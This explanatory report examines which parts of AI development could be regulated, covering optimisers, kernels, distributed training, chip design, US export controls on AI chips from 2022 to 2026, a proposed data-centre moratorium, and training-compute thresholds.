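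The first experiments with Muon were small. According to the blogger varunneal, it came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Muon's page on PyPI, an index of free Python software, records that it cut the time to train an accurate classifier of small images from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 chip. Someone also used it to match the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $175 of computing. Jordan's code page, *Muon optimizer*, reports that it improved the use of training examples by more than 30% and added less than 3% to running time.

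Larger developers then tried Muon. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters, and a paper on that work reported that Muon was twice as computationally efficient as AdamW. Magakyan and colleagues write that by June 2026 three leading open models, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, had been trained with it. The contest record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes, largely through refinements to Muon. PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, now includes the optimiser, so a hospital training a model to read scans can use it too.

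Unlike CUDA, Muon is specific to AI. Jordan intends it only for the matrices inside a neural network, with AdamW handling the other parameters. But it is not specific to frontier models, and the underlying mathematics is not specific to neural networks. A limit on computation would not have covered these first experiments, since the picture classifier trained in seconds and matching GPT-2 cost only $175. They would have fallen under a ban on research into more efficient training, as would every other entry in a hobbyists' contest.

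### Compilers and kernels

A chip often takes longer to move numbers to and from memory than to calculate with them. A compiler can reduce this traffic by combining operations. If a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to every entry and replaces the negative entries with zero, a simple compiler would have the chip write the whole matrix to memory after each operation and read it back for the next. XLA, a compiler that Google developed for machine learning, can often merge such operations so that the chip finishes each piece of the matrix before storing it. XLA also compiles programs written in JAX, including some that scientists use to simulate fluids and molecules.

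Triton is a programming language for writing kernels by hand. Philippe Tillet and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and OpenAI released a version in 2021. The programmer specifies what to do to a block of numbers, and Triton's compiler determines how to divide the block among the chip's arithmetic units and when to fetch each part from memory. People use Triton mostly for neural networks, but it can also process other numerical data, such as telescope observations.

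FlashAttention, a kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, has a clearer link to AI. Language models use an operation called attention, which compares every token in a text with the others. Each time it runs on a text of 8,192 tokens, it produces a table of about 67 million scores. The older method stored this table in the chip's main memory, read it back to turn the scores into percentages, stored the percentages, and read them back to combine information from the tokens.

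FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Each percentage depends on a whole row of scores, which the chip never holds all at once. The kernel therefore keeps a running total for each row and corrects its partial results as new blocks arrive. It gets the same answer, apart from rounding, without storing the full table. Working in blocks is an old technique in scientific computing. The attention operation is part of the transformer, but researchers also use transformers to predict protein shapes and forecast the weather.

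The time saved by a faster kernel depends on how much of the program's running time the kernel takes up. Suppose that matrix kernels take 60% of training time and an engineer makes them 1.2 times faster. The other 40% is unchanged, so training takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.2 = 0.9 of the original time. For a project like the larger Apertus model, which took about 6 million GPU hours, that would save 600,000 GPU hours. Even infinitely fast matrix kernels would leave the other 40%, so training could be at most 2.5 times faster. In a scientific program that spends only 5% of its time on matrix kernels, making them 1.2 times faster would save less than 1%.

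Google's figures show the same effect. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster by finding a better way to divide a large multiplication into pieces, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of the FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. Improvements like these usually leave the number of arithmetic operations unchanged, so training becomes faster and cheaper but counts the same toward a limit stated in FLOP.

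The same search system now helps people who have no part in building Gemini. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has used AlphaEvolve to write and test kernels on Frontier, a scientific supercomputer, where each candidate had to meet rules on numerical accuracy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also suggested new compiler strategies, which reduced the storage needed for software by nearly 9%. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That is plainly AI development, but for a financial business rather than a frontier laboratory. Any of these organizations could be a customer for the second test project, a compiler for faster matrix code.

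### Training across many machines

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to give each chip a copy of the model and different examples. After each step, the chips average their gradients using AllReduce, an operation that scientific programs also use, and all make the same change to their copies. Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also divide the model. They can put different layers on different chips, which pass results along like an assembly line, or split the matrices within a layer, which requires the chips to exchange data far more often. Meta split each layer of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, eight ways.

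Weather forecasters divide a map for much the same reason. AI work differs in the details of the division, as the optimizer Muon shows. AdamW treats each weight separately, so engineers can spread a matrix over many chips and let each update its own share, whereas Muon needs the whole matrix. *Dion* (2025) estimated that for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, Muon would add around 24 seconds to each training step for one group of matrices, or roughly nine months over the run's million or so steps. An earlier estimate had put the overhead at 0.5%, but it assumed that chips would not duplicate each other's work, and existing programs could not avoid duplication.

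*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Nvidia later addressed part of this problem by giving each chip complete layers to update. When other constraints force them to split a small layer, they copy the full matrix to every chip and have each one repeat the calculation, because communication is the bottleneck. For large layers, the chips share the calculation and exchange partial results. A weather model has no optimiser, so its developers would have no use for this code. A university training a modest language model might use it, and Nvidia has published a library of the optimisers.

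Anyone who runs thousands of machines has to deal with failures. If a chip breaks on average once in five years, a group of 16,000 has about nine failures a day, and in tightly coupled training one failure can stop all the chips. Programs therefore regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything needed to resume, and restart from the latest one after a crash. How often to save is a trade-off between the time spent saving and the amount of work that must be repeated after a crash. Scientists running long simulations used checkpoints well before large language models existed. An AI checkpoint differs mainly in that it contains the weights, the optimiser's records and the program's place in the data.

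Software that assigns jobs to machines is more general still. AlphaEvolve found a rule for Borg, Google's scheduling system, that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Google can use the recovered capacity for AI training or for any other job it runs.

The blogger mkotlikov describes a pretraining pipeline as "a data loader and a sharding strategy" in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a polemic against one company's attempt to filter such work. mkotlikov argues that none of it "carries a scale tag", so the same patterns appear in a frontier system and a small business's model. This is largely true of code but less true of settings. Khona and colleagues tested training steps that each processed up to 100 million tokens. At that rate, 90 steps would use up OpenWebText, a public collection of 9 billion tokens from 2019, so the setting makes sense only for someone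 with far more data. A reviewer who saw the settings as well as the code would therefore learn something about scale.

### Training over ordinary networks

In ordinary distributed training, the chips exchange gradients at every step, so they usually have to be close together on a very fast network. A model with 10 billion parameters has about 20 gigabytes of gradients, at two bytes per gradient. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which some homes have, takes 160 seconds, which might be many times longer than the calculation.

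Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps. The sites then share the changes in their weights, average them, and start again from the result. With a hundred steps between exchanges, the 160 seconds average out to 1.6 seconds per step, and sending the changes in a less precise number format reduces the time further. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them too rarely can make the model worse.

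Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. In their test with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished using DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), Llama 3 405B took over 600 times as much computation. Larger runs over ordinary networks may well have followed by 2026, so INTELLECT-1 is only a lower bound on the scale the method can reach.

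Phone makers use a technique related to low-communication training to improve keyboard suggestions without collecting everyone's typing. Low-communication training is less useful for weather forecasting, because the air over one part of the map affects the next part almost immediately, so the program can't wait a hundred steps to exchange data between them. It is therefore more specific to machine learning than most of the other software discussed here. But a rule against it would apply to training keyboard models as well as language models, and wouldn't affect any laboratory with all its chips in one building.

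### Chip design

As demand from AI grew, designers began to adapt chips to it. Google started using its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built around matrix multiplication, in 2015. Nvidia added units for multiplying small matrices to its data-centre GPUs in 2017. These units save space and energy by using less precise numbers, which are usually precise enough for neural networks but not for many scientific calculations. A chip with a lot of capacity for low-precision matrix arithmetic and little for high-precision is therefore more likely to be meant for AI. This is probably the clearest sign of AI in any of the shared tools, though scientists are learning to use such chips too, as in the Swiss weather model, which mixes precisions.

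AlphaEvolve also suggested removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU after checks that the circuit still gave correct answers. Google DeepMind reported that by May 2026 the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve in designing the next generation of TPUs. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory found in almost every modern processor. People had previously needed months to do this.

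Outside Google, the chipmaker Infineon has experimented with AlphaEvolve, and Substrate, a semiconductor company, used it to make simulations of how light prints circuits run several times faster. Such work can improve the chip in a car as well as one in an AI data centre. The same is true of the fourth test project, a processor with more memory bandwidth.

Chips made for AI also have other uses. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a hospital could have an outside company analyse records that the company can't read. These calculations are very slow on ordinary processors. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes using an AI system to speed them up on TPUs, which are chips made for AI. A rule that treated TPU programming as AI development would also restrict this cryptography.

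### Security

A model's weights are stored as files that can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk, and a thief who copies them avoids months of training. Developers protect secret weights much as banks protect account records, by limiting access, encrypting data and fixing flaws in their software. Little of this work is specific to AI, but a laboratory that did it badly might lose its lead to a competitor.

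Security work also supplies training tasks. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as breaking into a program. A developer can run software with a known flaw on an isolated machine, ask a model to exploit the flaw, and reward the model if it succeeds. Human students practise on similar exercises in "capture the flag" contests. An engineer could build the fifth test project, a tool that finds security flaws, to protect hospitals, and a laboratory could then use it unchanged to produce thousands of tasks. The tool's role in AI development would be visible only in the laboratory's training program.

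### Work specific to frontier models

Some research has little use outside the development of very large models. Developers have to decide how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data, which settings will keep training stable for months, and how to reward a model for work that no simple test can grade. They also run scaling experiments, training a series of small models and extrapolating the results to one too expensive to train twice.

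In a scaling experiment on Muon, Magakyan and colleagues trained models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured the strengths of the directions in each layer's gradients. In most layers these strengths shrink slowly as models grow, by a factor of about 3 for a model 100 times larger. In some of the last layers they shrink by a factor of up to 83, and the usual five rounds of the approximation would then fail to bring many of them close to one. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds in every layer, which takes more computing, while the MIT results would let a developer choose the number of rounds for each layer separately. The results mainly benefit developers training models far larger than any in the experiment, which itself needed comparatively little computing.

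Khona and colleagues' work on very large training steps is also aimed at big developers, since larger steps let a developer use more chips at once. On models of up to 72 billion parameters, AdamW got worse as the steps grew, while Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, stayed efficient up to 100 million tokens per step. SOAP became unstable at this size because it relied on slightly outdated information about the gradients, a fault that a small project might never notice. The researchers fixed it by updating that information at every step.

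A restriction could cover this kind of research and exempt compilers and networks. How much it would slow AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from such research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer some of the best evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, though they divide progress by innovation rather than by who could use it. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted reduction of 21.7 times, but the improvements together reduced it by only 7.9 times.

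The gains were much larger for bigger models. The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy accuracy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. A better division of the budget between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The paper compares the factors by their logarithms because they multiply, and by that measure the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gain.

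Most of the 88% did not come from frontier-specific work. The transformer accounts for 72%, and Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, with training runs that took a few days at most on eight GPUs. A rule limited to frontier models would not have covered that project. Chinchilla scaling, which accounts for about 16%, is a much clearer case of frontier research because it came from training hundreds of models to learn how to train bigger ones. All of these figures are uncertain. The experiments used transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument plausible but objects to how far the paper extends its trend lines.

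Better data may matter more than either. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh, reported in September 2026 on experiments that combined each year's public training methods with each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The data improved because people collected far more of the web and filtered it better, in some cases by training a classifier to predict which pages would help a model. Search engines also collect and filter the web, but they don't need such a classifier.

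Those experiments were small as well, and the gain from filtering may shrink in larger models, which can tolerate more low-quality text. Dwarkesh also doubts that efficiency is the right measure of work on models and systems. Much of that work, including FlashAttention, made it possible to use more chips and longer texts. By that standard, compilers, kernels and network libraries contributed more than the efficiency figures suggest, because developers needed them to use the larger compute budgets at which the transformer's advantage is greatest.

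None of these totals include reward design, because the studies measure only the first stage of training. Reward design may now be the most important kind of frontier-specific work. Dwarkesh attributes many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to models that reason before they answer improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would. Epoch AI found too little public data on the computing used in these later stages to work out a trend, so the overall share of frontier-specific work is unknown.

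## Limits on chips and data centres, 2022 to 2026

A government that can limit the accelerators all AI research runs on doesn't need to settle which research matters most. Chips are physical objects with published speeds, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and exporters have to ship them across a border. An official can also read a chip's data sheet much more easily than the code of a training program.

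American officials had measured computer performance for export controls for decades, but their formulas soon became outdated. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that one formula was replaced because it treated off-the-shelf machines much like specially ordered supercomputers, which mattered more to national security. The new formula counted only arithmetic on long, precise numbers, which simulations of weather and weapons need. Neural networks work well with shorter, less precise numbers, so the formula was a poor measure of an AI chip's performance.

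### The link limit of October 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, began requiring licences to export certain chips to China. It expected to refuse most applications. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting traffic to memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, also had to be at least 4,800.

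The link condition was a sensible way to single out chips for large training runs, because distributed training, unlike a computer game, needs chips to exchange data quickly. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, met both conditions. It could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s.

Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing the links. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so slowing them with a software setting would not have been enough. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. Both products were lawful, but an H800 could do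 about three times as much arithmetic as the A100 that the rule had stopped.

Commenters also questioned the arithmetic condition, which counted "bit-manipulation operations". One company asked whether that meant any data processing, including what an internet router does. Another commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials replied that they had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment and would not class a router or a DNA sequencer as a computer. They refused to exempt ordinary computers that contained a single controlled chip, because exporters could have used the exemption to ship the chips.

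### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule also replaced the test. It dropped the link condition, as the National Law Review noted, although the bureau told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping it. The new test used two numbers:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.
- Performance density = TPP ÷ the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors.

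MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, in theory, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure includes a speedup from skipping zeros, which the rule excludes. Without that speedup, the chip does 989.5 trillion operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, and dividing by its die area of 814 mm² gives a density of 19.4. For the RTX 4090, a gaming card, Nvidia's specifications list 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second without the speedup, or 330.3 trillion steps. Its TPP is 2 × 330.3 × 8 = 5,285, and dividing by its die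 area of 608.5 mm² gives a density of 8.7.

A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. One official called this a "bright line restriction", according to Export Compliance Daily. For chips in a lower tier, an exporter could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection. That tier started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

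The bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so all four would need licences.

The table applies the formula to Nvidia's specifications for each product. Speeds are in GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed | Memory speed |
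|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 64 | 1,008 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The 2022 rule didn't cover the RTX 4090 because the card has no special links and exchanges data through an ordinary slot. The 2023 rule covered the unchanged card because the bureau had removed the link condition. The bureau tried to protect consumer products by exempting chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", but only if their TPP was below 4,800. An exporter could still send the card to China after notifying the bureau, if officials didn't object.

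Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D in December 2023, with about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,707. Nvidia said the new card was about 5% slower in games. Its performance density is still 7.7, well over the limit for data-centre chips, so its exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets it. Nvidia also uses the same chip design in cards it sells for data centres.

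The formula also covers scientific hardware. AMD's MI250X, the chip in the Frontier supercomputer, can do 95.7 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 6,100 without the low-precision arithmetic that AI favours. The bureau probably didn't regard this as a mistake, since it was also worried about supercomputers that simulate weapons, but a Chinese weather service would need the same licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the rule as written would also cover a fast enough general-purpose processor, although officials had left such processors off their list of examples.

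### The H20 and the rules of 2026

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 threshold. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of it switched off, and the idle area helps lower the density.

The 2023 test did not count memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, so a developer would need 6.7 H20s to match the theoretical output of one H100. But in inference, the chip has to fetch weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so an H20 can compete with an H100. This matters for AI development too, because reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference.

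In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all because of its memory and link speeds. By July, according to Nvidia, they had promised to grant licences.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing threshold to fit chips already on sale. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so it falls just within the limits. Exporters must have an independent laboratory test samples from their shipments, and can send China no more than half of what they have shipped to American customers.

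The fourth test project is a processor with more memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth would not have changed the chip's result under the 2022 and 2023 tests. Under the 2026 policy, it could return a chip to presumed refusal, even if the buyer wanted the chip for weather forecasts.

A factory making chips to another company's design may not know how fast the finished product will be. The rules therefore treat certain advanced chips as restricted data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. One way is to attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and some laptop processors have roughly as many.

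A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing. A Chinese company had been able to use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about 760 H100s. The Apertus team used about 4,000 chips of similar speed at once, so the threshold is far below the size of a frontier training run.

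The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) had already set a bulk limit, letting an exporter send one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The November rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, a customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers and use low-communication training to combine them. The threshold applies equally to 800 chips simulating car crashes and 800 training a language model, but the rule has a separate exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

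The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the hardware as "super intelligence (SI) chips", although the threshold measures arithmetic. The November rule also rescinded most of the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), including its control on the weights of certain advanced models. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that framework.

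### DeepSeek's work on the H800

While the H800 was still legal to export, it gave engineers in China a reason to work on communication software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, it sends each token to 8 of 256 groups of weights, called experts. The experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips. Each chip could exchange data at about 160 GB/s in practice with chips in the same machine, but at only 50 GB/s with other machines. Without special measures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.

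DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines. A token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and the chip that receives it passes it on through the faster links inside. The engineers also wrote a schedule that sends one batch of tokens while the chip calculates with another. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic, and tuned the communication code in PTX, a language closer to the hardware than CUDA. DeepSeek reported that nearly all the communication then overlapped with computation. Training took about 2.8 million GPU hours on 2,048 H800s, less than half as many as the larger of the Apertus models took.

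A second DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), connects some of these choices to the export limit. Meta had split the matrices within a layer across chips when training Llama 3, but DeepSeek's engineers avoided this during training because the H800's links were too slow. They also gave each machine eight fast network cards to compensate.

In February 2025 DeepSeek published DeepEP, a library for this kind of communication, which American laboratories can also use. The export rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 text, covered software "specially designed" to develop or produce the controlled chips, which does not include a library that merely runs on them. The third test project, a library that synchronises thousands of machines, and a compiler for faster matrix code would both be outside the rule for the same reason.

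People disagree about how much the slow links mattered. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's decisions made sense only for a company limited to H800s, and that with H100s it would probably have used more chips and fewer optimisations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of DeepSeek's model roughly fit an existing trend of falling costs. Amodei supports the controls and runs a competitor, but his claim about the trend doesn't depend on either.

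DeepSeek's own papers support a narrower claim than Thompson's. The slow links explain why the engineers didn't split layers. But the worst bottleneck was the network between machines, which the export rule had not slowed. Many H100 owners used the same kind of network, so the scheduling would have helped them too. The model also saved computing by using few parameters per token and doing much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and both techniques are useful with fast links. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s for comparison, so the effect of the slower links on training is unknown.

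### A definition of an AI data centre

Data centres are even harder to hide than chips. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as all the buildings and equipment on connected sites, under common ownership or control, that meet either of these tests:

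- Use: they "are used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- Power: their capacity or peak load is "in excess of 20 megawatts", and their design either supplies "20 kilowatts or more of electrical power to a single server rack" or uses "cooling systems that circulate liquid to individual hardware components" or submerge the hardware.

The power test applies whether or not the site runs any AI. A 50-megawatt cloud centre that hosts websites, company databases and email doesn't qualify if it cools its racks with air and supplies each with less than 20 kilowatts. If the owner equips one room for denser racks, the whole site may qualify, because the wording refers to a single rack. Two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 systems would exceed 20 kilowatts, and forty ordinary servers drawing 500 watts each would reach it. The owner might also meet the use test by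 renting chips to AI companies, although the bill doesn't define "at scale".

Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge, draws more than 20 megawatts at full load and cools its processors with liquid, so it would count as an AI data centre even if it ran only climate models. The laboratory could keep using it but could not upgrade it or build a successor of that size. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer draws only about 7 megawatts, so a similar machine in the United States would not meet the power test. Training the language model Apertus might still bring it under the use test, and then the weather service could not get an upgrade either. An exemption for scientific computers would protect both the forecasts and the language model.

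The drafters may not mind all of this. Their conditions for ending the moratorium include protecting electricity bills and the environment, and a large data centre strains the local grid whatever it computes. But the bill has a large gap as a restriction on AI development, because existing data centres could keep training models. It doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as "upgrading".

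The bill's export ban relies more heavily on purpose. It covers "semiconductors, integrated circuits, and products containing integrated circuits", which would include a washing machine, whereas the summary *Section by Section* describes the covered goods as "advanced AI chips and computing hardware". The ban applies only if the hardware is for an AI data centre or for training or deploying AI models at scale, and only if the destination lacks comparable laws. The bill expressly limits its definition of an AI data centre to the section on construction, which leaves the term undefined in the export section. A court would probably apply the earlier definition, in which case an exporter could not send network switches to a foreign weather centre that met the power test.

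### The case for an imperfect limit

People who favour hardware limits can concede many of these errors. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters can be detected, chips can be counted, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, and very few companies can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

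Licence numbers partly support this. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 policy to add about 100 applications a year, far fewer than Google alone had feared it would need under the intrusion-software proposal. Chip rules still require companies to do a lot of checking. One commenter on the 2022 rule estimated that companies would have to analyse or mark tens of millions of components, software products and other items.

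A limit can also slow a developer without stopping it. A company that can buy only H20s has to house, power and connect several times as many chips for a training run as it would with H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Heim argued in January 2025 that the controls had not yet had time to take full effect, because Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought before the limits tightened. If that is right, DeepSeek's success was only weak evidence that the controls had failed.

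This case is much stronger for large training runs than for small experiments. A chip limit would hardly have affected the first experiments with Muon, and anyone can use the method on chips they already own. Each such improvement lets someone train a better model on the same number of chips, so regulators would have to keep tightening the limit to get the same delay. Some later proposals went further by capping unmonitored chips and banning some chip research, while others limited the total computation in a training run. A cap on unmonitored chips would restrict far more ordinary computing than the export rules do, since a domestic hospital or weather service would face the same cap as an AI company.

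## Limits on training computation, 2023 to 2026

A cap on the computation used in a training run would restrict only one use of chips, so hospitals and weather services could still own as many as they liked. Lawmakers would also not have to define artificial intelligence, which they had found very hard.

### Defining an AI system

In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force that had eighteen months to work out how the city should handle its "automated decision systems". O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, recounts that a city agency objected at one hearing that the definition of these systems might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end, the task force was only trying to settle which systems needed oversight.

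National governments have also had trouble defining AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collected 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and another third had no definition.

More specific wording goes out of date. An influential definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" as the outputs of AI. As O'Shaughnessy notes, that arguably left out programs that write text or make pictures, so a later European draft added "content". Sun and colleagues found that most definitions in laws and technical standards derive from a few sources, especially the OECD's definition, and share their ambiguities.

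The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Autonomy comes in degrees and adapting is optional, so whether the definition covers a piece of software depends almost entirely on whether the software "infers". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude ordinary spreadsheets, database searches, chess programs that search through moves by fixed rules, and forecasts that just repeat a historical average.

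The guidelines also exclude programs that speed up established methods of optimisation or simulation, so a weather model can use machine learning to approximate clouds and turbulence without counting as an AI system. This helps forecasters, but the guidelines name logistic regression among the established methods, and a bank can use it to decide who gets a loan. Simple methods can do harm, and O'Shaughnessy gives the example of the British exam-grading algorithm of 2020, which relied on decades-old statistics and caused such an outcry that senior officials resigned.

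Even a perfect definition of an AI system would not determine which work counts as AI development. A compiler or a network library isn't an AI system, however much it helps someone build one. The Act also exempts research and development on a product before it reaches the market.

### Counting operations

General-purpose models made it harder to define AI by what it does, since one model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that all these uses tend to share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computation used. Regulators like such features because they are easy to define and measure, though Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for many harms. Computation is a better guide to what a model can do than most other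 technical features. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a model's prediction error falls predictably as training computation increases.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For the larger Apertus model, the usual rule of thumb gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector could check this against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' theoretical speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Apertus, the two methods agree if the chips ran at about 30% of an H100's theoretical speed, which is plausible for a run of that size.

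Four rules have used such a count:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | In force |
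| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Public safety reports, with extra duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | In effect since January 2026 |
| US control on model weights (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | An export licence for unpublished weights | Never enforced, and rescinded in November 2026 |

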